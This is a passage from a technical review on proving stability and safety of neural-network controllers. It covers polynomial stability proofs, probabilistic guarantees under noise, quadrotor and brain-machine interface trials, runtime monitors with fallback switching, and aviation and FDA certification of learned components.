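Branch and bound needs a candidate for $V$. *Contributions to Semialgebraic-Set-Based Stability Verification of Dynamical Systems with Neural-Network-Based Controllers* (Detailleur, Wahby and colleagues, 2025) instead uses one convex optimisation to search for $V$ and prove that it decreases. It extends an earlier method for feedforward controllers to the recurrent equilibrium networks that Revay and colleagues designed. The extension adds the network's memory to the plant state and treats the rest of the network as a memoryless controller of this larger system. Deciding stability is NP-hard in general even with a single neuron, so the search may fail on a stable loop.

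The method describes each activation with polynomial equations and inequalities. For a ReLU unit with input $r$ and output $q$, these are

$$q \ge 0, \qquad q - r \ge 0, \qquad q\,(q - r) = 0$$

and only the true output satisfies all three, so this description is tighter than the bounds in Gu and colleagues' matrix inequality. No finite set of polynomial conditions describes tanh exactly, so Detailleur and colleagues propose a similar function that does have an exact description:

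$$\hat\phi(r) = \frac{1.171\,r}{\sqrt{1 + (1.171\,r)^2}}$$

An engineer who expects to need a proof can train the network with this function from the start.

Detailleur and colleagues also warn that finding a function that decreases at every step is not enough for a local stability proof. The system $x_{t+1} = 2x_t$ is unstable, yet on $|x| \le 0.5$ the function $V(x) = (x^2 - 4)^2/5$ decreases at every step from any nonzero state. This is because $V$ has a local maximum at the target, $x = 0$, so it decreases as the state moves away. A solver that checks only the decrease would accept this function. The proof must also show that $V$ has its minimum at the target, so they restrict the search to functions that do.

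These proofs cover unlimited time, but only for plants with polynomial equations and no noise. Earlier work using the same approach handled feedforward controllers with up to several hundred neurons.

### Proofs for random disturbances

With unbounded noise, the engineer can at best prove that the loop probably converges. *Verifying Probabilistic Regions of Attraction with Neural Lyapunov Functions for Stochastic Systems* (Su, De Sterck and Liu, 2025) defines the *p-region of attraction* as the set of starting states from which the system converges to its target with probability at least $p$.

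Suppose that the expected value of $V$ falls over time wherever $V < c$, except at the target. Su and colleagues prove that

$$P(\text{the state stays where } V < c \text{ and converges}) \ge 1 - \frac{V(x_0)}{c}$$

Since $V$ doesn't rise on average, its expected value when the state leaves the region is at most $V(x_0)$. $V$ equals $c$ at the moment of leaving, so the probability of leaving is at most $V(x_0)/c$. If $V(x_0)$ is a tenth of $c$, the system converges with probability at least 90%.

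A trained neural network served as $V$ for the reversed Van der Pol oscillator, with Gaussian noise proportional to each of its two state variables. The solver dReal confirmed the required decrease in $V$ over most of the region but not close to the target, where the network was inaccurate. A quadratic function covers that part. The two probability bounds multiply, so if the state reaches the inner region with probability at least 0.8 and converges from there with probability at least 0.9, it converges with probability at least 0.72. The neural function gave a larger verified region than either a quadratic or a polynomial one.

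In this example, noise sometimes helped the system converge. Su and colleagues ran 10,000 simulations from a point outside the noise-free system's region of attraction, and more than 10% converged.

The theorem requires the noise to vanish at the target, which rules out gusts and ordinary sensor noise. With persistent noise the state never settles, so the engineer has to prove something weaker, such as that the state has only a small chance of leaving the safe region within a given time. By a standard result, if the expected value of $V$ rises by at most $b$ in any step, the chance that $V$ reaches $c$ within $T$ steps is at most $(V(x_0) + bT)/c$.

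The usefulness of this bound depends heavily on the choice of $V$. For the example plant with exact measurements and $u = -0.794\,x$, suppose the bound is applied to the probability that the deviation reaches 10 within an hour, or 72,000 steps at 20 per second. With $V = x^2$, $b$ is 1 and $c$ is 100, so the bound passes 100% after five seconds. With $V = e^{0.3x^2}$, $b$ is 0.58 and $c$ is about $10^{13}$, so the bound for the whole hour is about four in a billion. This figure requires no flight hours to establish, unlike a failure rate estimated from trials, but it relies on the disturbances being Gaussian far into their tails and on the actuator having no limits.

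### What each proof assumes

The proofs differ in the loops they cover as well as in their treatment of time and noise:

| Source | Controller | Time covered | Noise | Plant in the proof |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everett and colleagues | Memoryless network, noisy readings | Fixed number of steps | Bounded | Known linear equations |
| ArjomandBigdeli and colleagues | Memoryless network, camera images | Unlimited | Bounded variation in the images | Known equations and an image generator |
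| Zhang and Xu | Recurrent network, full state | Five time steps | None | Trained network |
| Brix and colleagues | Network with a learned observer | Unlimited, if the boxes cover the region | None | Known equations |
| Detailleur and colleagues | Recurrent equilibrium network | Unlimited | None | Known polynomial equations |
| Su and colleagues | Already part of the system's equations | Unlimited, with a stated probability | Gaussian, vanishing at the target | Known equations |

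None of these rows covers an unrestricted recurrent controller with noisy partial measurements over unlimited time. For a linear plant, the matrix inequalities and contracting networks from the earlier sections come closer, because their designers chose the network's form with the proof in mind.

Most of these proofs also treat the network's calculations as exact, while a flight computer rounds every result. In a stable loop, the engineer can treat rounding as another small disturbance. On the example plant under LQG control, an error of one millionth in each command moves the state by at most about four millionths. But very close to the target, rounding can raise $V$ by more than the exact loop would lower it, so the real loop settles into a narrow band around the target.

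Rounding can also make two verifiers disagree. Before 2026, the competition accepted counterexamples that met a problem's constraints within a small tolerance, so according to Ladner and colleagues, one tool could prove a property while another refuted it, and the rules could count both as correct. A counterexample's input must now satisfy the constraints exactly, and the organisers recompute the network's output with a fixed version of the software. If the output violates the property only within a tolerance of 0.0001, the tool still earns its points, but the result no longer counts against another tool's proof. Ladner and colleagues concede that this recomputation is also rounded, so it cannot settle borderline cases. An engineer can avoid most such cases by requiring $V$ to fall by a definite margin.

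Verifiers can also give wrong answers. Brix and colleagues report that in 2024 the tool Marabou could declare problems free of counterexamples when some existed, because the optimiser it relied on wrongly reported that no solution was possible. SobolBox, a 2025 competition entry, searches for violations by sampling, and its developers describe its "no violation" verdict as high-confidence but unsound. The competition deducts 150 points for a wrong answer and awards 10 for a right one. An assessor should find out whether a tool's "verified" means a proof, and repeat important checks with a second tool that uses a different method.

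## Hardware trials, supervision in operation and certification

A stability proof applies to a model of the plant, which may leave out effects such as delays and gusts. Flight tests include these effects, but only as they occur in the conditions flown. Eschmann and colleagues tested their quadrotor policy on real aircraft and give no stability proof for it.

### One recurrent controller on ten quadrotors

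The researchers first used reinforcement learning to train 1,000 teacher networks, each for a different simulated quadrotor. The teachers received the exact state, including the motor speeds and the random force that simulated wind. A single recurrent student then learned to reproduce the teachers' motor commands from its own history of inputs and actions. After a short warm-up, the student flew the simulated aircraft itself, so it learned from the states its own errors produced, which avoids the usual weakness of imitation learning. Training the teachers took about 34 hours on one laptop, and training the student took 1.9 hours. An earlier attempt to train one recurrent policy directly by reinforcement learning showed no sign of converging.

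The main flight test was a repeated figure-eight. When each loop took 10 seconds, the root-mean-square tracking error ranged from 0.07 to 0.19 metres across the quadrotors, with a mean of 0.11. At 5.5 seconds per loop, the mean rose to 0.20. On one quadrotor, the Crazyflie, the policy's error on the faster loop was 0.19 metres, compared with 0.17 for a network trained only for that aircraft and 0.23 and 0.25 for two other neural policies.

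Those baselines are all neural networks, so the comparison doesn't show how the policy would do against a well-tuned classical controller. It also doesn't show how far the policy's cost is from the best achievable. AL-Sunni and colleagues likewise object that none of the generalist robot policies they review is measured against a known optimum.

The policy also worked in conditions outside its training. It flew outdoors in a wind of about 7 metres per second with gusts up to 10. After a blow from below tipped the aircraft past 90 degrees, it recovered with some loss of height. It also kept flying with mismatched propellers, although every simulated quadrotor had four identical ones.

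The length of the flights is more informative about stability. Training used sequences of 500 steps, or five seconds, but Eschmann and colleagues often flew for several minutes, until the battery was empty. Three minutes is 18,000 steps at the training rate, long enough to reveal slow instability that a ten-second simulation can miss.

The controller also failed in ways other than the vertical oscillations already described. Training covered thrust-to-weight ratios only up to 5, and a simulated quadrotor with a ratio of 12 flew with a substantial height error. Limiting its thrust to a ratio of 5 restored excellent tracking. On the fastest courses, some of the small quadrotors stayed stable but overshot so far that the figure-eight was barely recognisable. Eschmann and colleagues did not push the larger aircraft to their limits, to avoid crashes, so those limits are unknown.

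A conventional filter, sometimes combined with a motion-capture system, still supplied the state in all of these flights, so the trials are evidence only about replacing the feedback law.

### Decoding movement from the brain

Brain-machine interfaces are a better place to look for a replaced filter. Electrodes in the motor cortex record neural activity, and a decoder turns it into the movement of a cursor or a prosthetic hand. Many decoders are Kalman filters whose state is a velocity. According to *Brain-machine interface cursor position only weakly affects monkey and human motor cortical activity*, most of them reduce in use to

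$$v_t = M_1 v_{t-1} + M_2 y_t$$

where $v_t$ is the cursor's velocity, $y_t$ the vector of neural measurements, and $M_1$ and $M_2$ are fixed matrices. In practice $M_1$ is diagonal with entries below one. The decoder is then stable by itself, and if the neural signal stops, the cursor coasts to a halt. With an entry of 0.9, for example, it loses half its speed in about seven steps.

The Kalman filter's optimality theorem offers little assurance when a person or animal controls a cursor through a decoder. The user sees the cursor and corrects it, acting as a second controller whose behaviour no one can write as a matrix. A decoder that predicts recorded movements more accurately does not necessarily give better control, and only closed-loop tests can show whether it does.

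*Real-time brain-machine interface in non-human primates achieves high-velocity prosthetic finger movements* reports a test in which two monkeys controlled virtual fingers through either a neural network or the ReFIT Kalman filter, the standard decoder for this task. Over seven days, the networks achieved 36% higher throughput, a measure that combines speed and accuracy. The researchers then gave the Kalman filter advantages that included ten months of extra practice for the animal and parameters calibrated by experiment. The best network still had 14% higher throughput and 45% higher peak finger velocity.

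Tuning the baseline reduced the network's lead, as it did in Greenberg and colleagues' radar problem, but here some of the lead remained. The researchers attribute it to better decoding of fast movements, perhaps because the network can learn separate weights for positive and negative velocities, while a linear filter has to use the same weights for both.

This network did replace the filter, and no stability or optimality theorem applies to it. But it was feedforward, so the experiment is evidence for nonlinear decoding and doesn't test whether a trained memory is better than the Kalman filter's. The result is also hard to transfer to an aircraft, because the user could correct errors here, while nothing else in the aircraft's control loop would compensate for a poor estimate.

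### Insulin pumps

Automated insulin systems read a glucose sensor and adjust a pump. Several use a predictive controller, which needs more memory and computation than a small device can easily supply, so researchers have trained neural networks to reproduce its doses.

*Artificial Pancreas and Closed-Loop Insulin Delivery* describes a randomised crossover trial in which the same people used both the network and the predictive controller. Glucose stayed within the target range 86.1% of the time with the network and 87.5% with the predictive controller. It was dangerously low 1.9% of the time with the network and 1.8% with the predictive controller. The network needed a sixth of the predictive controller's computation.

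A second pilot trial, summarised in *Clinical Effectiveness, Safety, and Implementation of Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Insulin Management Systems*, tested a system called AIDANET on six adults for a week each. Its network takes up 11 kilobits, compared with about 3,500 for the previous version. In a retrospective comparison, 99% of its doses were within 0.0317 units of the original algorithm's, and the two never differed when glucose was below 70 mg/dL. However, at one dose every five minutes, differences of 0.0317 units would add up to 0.38 units per hour if they were always in the same direction.

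Average glucose was lower with AIDANET than in a week of usual care, but usual care meant various commercial systems, so the difference is weak evidence about the network itself. The trial was also too short to show that failures are rare. Six weeks of use is about 1,000 hours, and even with no failures in that time, the $3/n$ rule would only support a failure rate below one every two weeks.

In both trials, a network matched an existing controller with less computation, as Xie and colleagues also found for the chemical reactor. The clinical evidence from the two trials covers only the participants.

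### What the filter can detect as a monitor

An engineer who can't prove that a trained network is safe can supervise it instead. The Kalman filter stays in the loop as a monitor, and a switch hands control to a fallback controller when something goes wrong. The fallback might be the old LQG controller, with a proven region of attraction. The network then needs no proof, provided the switch always acts while the state is inside that region.

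The filter computes how large its innovations should be, so the obvious monitor raises an alarm when one exceeds, say, three standard deviations. On the example plant with a correct model, this threshold would produce a false alarm once in 370 readings, or every 18 seconds at 20 readings per second. If each false alarm switched control to the fallback for 30 steps, the fallback would fly the aircraft about 7% of the time. False alarms would come about every 13 minutes at four standard deviations and once a day at five, but raising the threshold also delays the response to a real fault.

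On a linear plant, the filter's innovations don't depend on the commands, provided the filter receives those commands. A network could therefore drive the plant steadily away from its target while every innovation remained normal. An innovation alarm detects that the model has stopped fitting, for example because an actuator has weakened or a sensor is failing, but it doesn't detect a bad controller. To detect that, the monitor has to check the estimated state.

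The innovation alarm also misses some sensor faults. Suppose the example plant's sensor suddenly develops a constant offset of 5. The first innovation shifts by 5, just under three standard deviations, so the alarm has slightly less than an even chance of triggering. The filter then absorbs most of the offset into its estimate, and later innovations shift by at most 1.7, about one standard deviation. Meanwhile, under LQG control, the plant settles 8.9 away from its target. Averaging 16 innovations would make the shift clear, but that takes 0.8 seconds, by which time the plant has moved.

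Switching to a fallback that reads the same sensor through the same filter wouldn't help in this case, because it would hold the plant in the same wrong state. The engineer has to give the fallback another sensor or show separately that such offsets can't occur.

### Threshold and delay in the proof

A worst-case calculation shows how the safety proof depends on the alarm's settings. It assumes that the example plant's commands are limited to ±1.6 and that the disturbance and sensor noise each stay within ±0.1. The filter's error then never exceeds 0.31. The fallback, which is the LQG controller with its command clipped at the limit, can recover from any state smaller than 7.5, because at 7.5 the plant's growth of 1.5 plus the largest disturbance equals the largest command.

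The monitor raises an alarm when the estimate exceeds a threshold $h$. Just before the alarm, the true state can be as large as $h + 0.31$. In the worst case the network pushes outwards with full force, so that

$$x_{t+1} = 1.2\,x_t + 1.6 + 0.1$$

which makes $x + 8.5$ grow by 20% per step. One such step takes the estimate past the threshold. If the system then loses $d$ more steps before the fallback's first command, the state is still recoverable only if

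$$(h + 8.81)\times 1.2^{\,d+1} < 16$$

| Steps lost after the alarm | Highest safe threshold |
|---|---|
| 0 | 4.5 |
| 1 | 2.3 |
| 2 | 0.44 |
| 3 | None |

With three lost steps, or 0.15 seconds at 20 steps per second, no threshold is safe. With two, the highest safe threshold is 0.44, barely above the 0.43 that the estimate can reach under faultless LQG control. A learned controller that moved the plant any more than LQG does would keep setting off the alarm. If an engineer chose a threshold of 2.3 from flight data and only later found a second step of delay in the switch, the guarantee would no longer hold.

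Limiting what the network can do leaves more time to respond to a failure. If the only credible failure were a command stuck at zero, a threshold of 2.3 would allow four lost steps instead of one. A limit on the network's outward command, enforced outside the network, has a similar effect.

The fallback also has to be ready, so its filter should run all the time and receive every command actually sent. If the filter started only at the switch, a wrong first estimate could push the plant past the point of recovery, as in the earlier example with limited commands.

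### How often to switch

After a recovery, there must be a rule for when to return control to the network. *Ensuring the Safety of Uncertified Linear State-Feedback Controllers via Switching* (2022) studies this for a linear feedback gain learned from noisy data. A fallback gain takes over when the size of the state reaches a threshold and stays in control for a fixed *dwell time*. In the paper's trial, the learned gain alone made the state grow exponentially. The state oscillated around the threshold with a dwell time of one step, but a single switch was enough with 30 steps because the learned gain had time to improve as more data arrived.

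In the example plant, handing control back to the network too early worsens performance, even if the network never improves. Suppose the network always pushes outwards at 1.6, the threshold is 4, and there is no noise or delay. If the network regains control as soon as the state drops below 4, the state stays between 3.2 and 6.4 indefinitely, with a mean square of about 24. If the fallback keeps control for 30 steps each time, it brings the state almost to zero before the network takes over again, and the mean square drops to about 4.3. The loop is safe in both cases, but it does not control the state well in either.

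Frequent switching can also be dangerous. Two controllers that are each stable can make the state grow when they alternate, as happened with the two filter gains in the position–velocity example. Suppose that under either controller the state satisfies

$$\|x_t\| \le \kappa\,\rho^t\,\|x_0\|, \qquad \rho < 1$$

where $\kappa$ allows for temporary growth. If each controller stays in charge for $\tau$ steps, the state is sure to shrink between switches when $\kappa\rho^\tau < 1$. With $\kappa = 5$ and $\rho = 0.9$, that takes 16 steps. The dwell time is therefore part of the proof in the same way as the threshold. A minimum dwell time conflicts with the need to switch quickly in an emergency, so the engineer would normally impose it only on handing control back to the network.

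A recurrent network's memory may be out of date when it regains control from the fallback. The network can keep receiving readings and the fallback's commands while it is inactive, or it can restart with an empty memory. Eschmann and colleagues reset the memory when they activated their policy in mid-air. A pilot had manually accelerated the quadrotor to 4.5 metres per second, and the policy brought it to a hover. A proof for repeated switching would have to cover every memory state in which the network can resume.

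### What supervision guarantees

Under the stated limits on noise, delay and commands, the example plant's state stays within the recoverable range whatever the network does. This safety guarantee is strong because it still holds after the network is retrained. It does not extend to optimality, because the network can perform arbitrarily badly below the threshold. If the disturbances are Gaussian, the guarantee can hold only with some probability over a limited time.

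*Safe and Efficient Switching Mechanism Design for Uncertified Linear Controller* (2022) uses the learned controller only while its command differs from the fallback controller's by no more than a bound $M$. The paper proves that the average quadratic cost then stays finite for any learned gain, even a destabilising one, because the loop behaves like the fallback loop with a small bounded disturbance added.

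The excess-cost identity bounds the excess cost directly when the plant is linear, the model is exact, the actuator has no limits and the fallback is the LQG controller. On the example plant, the excess is at most $2.95\,M^2$, so $M = 0.5$ allows at most 0.74, or 13% of the optimal cost. The fallback is already optimal under those assumptions, so the network cannot improve on it. On a real plant where the network might do better, a small $M$ also limits the possible improvement.

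*Regret-Guaranteed Safe Switching* (2026) goes further by treating a plant whose unknown dynamics change from time to time. The algorithm uses a learned controller only when the data so far are enough to certify that it stabilises the plant, and otherwise runs the fallback. It also uses the data to compute how long each set of dynamics must stay active to keep the growth of the state under control. The number of steps spent on the fallback grows only as a power of the logarithm of the total number of steps, and the paper's bound on lost performance depends on this. The result applies to linear plants with a quadratic cost and a measured state, so it doesn't yet cover a loop that needs a filter.

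Aviation researchers call this kind of supervision *run-time assurance*. *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (2026) assesses it as one way to reduce the risk of learned components, and concludes that safety assurance and certification must still advance significantly before such components can be used in safety-critical airborne systems.

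### What aviation authorities accept

Aviation software has a *design assurance level* (DAL) from A to E, set by how serious a failure would be. Level A is for failures that could destroy the aircraft, such as the loss of a critical flight-control loop. A function that only advises the pilot may be at level D.

The rules for learned components were still incomplete in December 2026. The joint standard, ED-324 in Europe and ARP6983 in the United States, is a draft that European and US authorities have helped to shape. *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a presentation by the SAE International and EUROCAE committee, gave a target publication date of June 2026. The page for EUROCAE's *WG-114*, the working group responsible, now gives 31 December 2026.

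The first edition described in the presentation covers only networks that are trained offline by supervised learning and don't change in use, and developers can't use it for anything above level C. The committee left reinforcement learning for a second edition, and a report on the gaps in that area is due in June 2027.

These limits separate the designs described earlier by training method. KalmanNet learns from recorded true states, and AL-Sunni and colleagues' transformer learns from recorded LQG commands, so both use supervised learning. Gu and colleagues' controllers have a stability proof but are trained by policy gradient, a form of reinforcement learning, which the first edition does not cover. The quadrotor policy combines both methods, because a supervised student learned from teachers trained by reinforcement learning. The limit at level C excludes any loop whose failure could bring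 down an aircraft, regardless of training method.

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has taken a similar position. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer compare the two authorities from the viewpoint of manufacturers in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*. They quote EASA as initially accepting only applications that have no learned components at levels A or B and use only offline supervised learning.

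A verified fallback doesn't automatically solve this problem. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, EASA does not reduce the assurance level merely because the learned component is part of a larger system. An applicant who wants credit for a monitor and a fallback would have to justify it in the aircraft's safety assessment.

EASA's rules are also still proposals. In a paper for a September 2026 conference, EASA (2026) lists a set of detailed specifications proposed in November 2025 and a third issue of its concept paper, published in June 2026. The specifications respond to the EU's AI Act. Avionics and Testing Innovations' *EASA’s first regulatory proposal on Artificial Intelligence for Aviation* says a second proposal, planned for 2026, will apply this general framework to the rules of each aviation domain. In its announcement of the concept paper, EASA (2026) says the new issue adds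 reinforcement learning and advanced automation, in which a human may not be present. Comments closed on 12 August.

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has no separate rule for learned components. Its *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* starts from the existing regulations, which require a system to perform its intended function without introducing an unacceptable hazard. The roadmap distinguishes *learned* AI, which stays under the designer's control, from *learning* AI, which adapts in operation, and calls for separate methods for each. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that the first approvals will be for models that don't change after deployment.

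A recurrent network doesn't fit clearly into that scheme. Its weights are fixed, but the quadrotor policy uses its memory to adapt to each aircraft. A Kalman filter's memory also changes in flight, and nobody regards the filter as learning, which is a good argument for classifying a network by whether its weights are fixed. An applicant would still be wise to agree on the classification with the FAA before training the network.

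A neural network built by Collins Aerospace has already been through the FAA's process. The compact network replaces a heavier calculation in a level D function that recommends a cruising altitude to the pilot, who always makes the decision. Collins described the network's design and operating conditions, its training data and process, and its test results. The FAA approved a method for showing compliance but did not relax its usual requirements. The case sets a precedent for approving a fixed network, but an advisory function at level D is much less critical than a control loop at level A.

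### The evidence they ask for

EASA asks for evidence about the learning process as well as its result. Bezzecchi and colleagues list requirements for data quality and traceability, tests on independent datasets, measurable limits on how much performance may drop on new inputs, and proof that moving the network to the aircraft's computer doesn't change its behaviour. EASA also asks how the operator will detect data drift and falling performance in service, and logging the innovations could be part of the answer.

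The FAA pays more attention to the finished network, and is concerned that the joint standard puts too much emphasis on process. It expects applicants to set requirements for six properties:

- how precisely the output matches the expected output
- how the network behaves inside and outside its intended conditions
- its expected error
- the statistical confidence in its outputs
- how sensitive its output is to a small change in the input
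- how completely the data cover the valid inputs

Neither set of requirements mentions a stability proof. But an engineer could answer some of these questions better with the results from earlier sections than with testing. A recurrent equilibrium network's built-in gain bound guarantees a limit on its sensitivity. A region of attraction shows how the loop behaves from every starting state in a stated set, including states missing from the training data. For expected error, the engineer can report the measured deviation from the LQG command. Bezzecchi and colleagues say that EASA is also exploring formal methods and run-time monitors as acceptable means of compliance.

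A proof won't replace the rest of the evidence, because it depends on a plant model that the certification authority must also accept. It is most useful at level A, where flights and simulations alone can hardly support the required failure rate.

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates closed-loop medical devices in the United States and is more open to later changes. Under guidance it finalised in December 2024, a manufacturer can submit a *predetermined change control plan* with the device. The plan describes the intended changes to the learned software, how the manufacturer will test them and what effect they may have. If the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application each time. A stability proof for an insulin controller could support the tests in such a plan, but people's responses to insulin vary from day to day, and the proof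 would cover only the variation included in its model.
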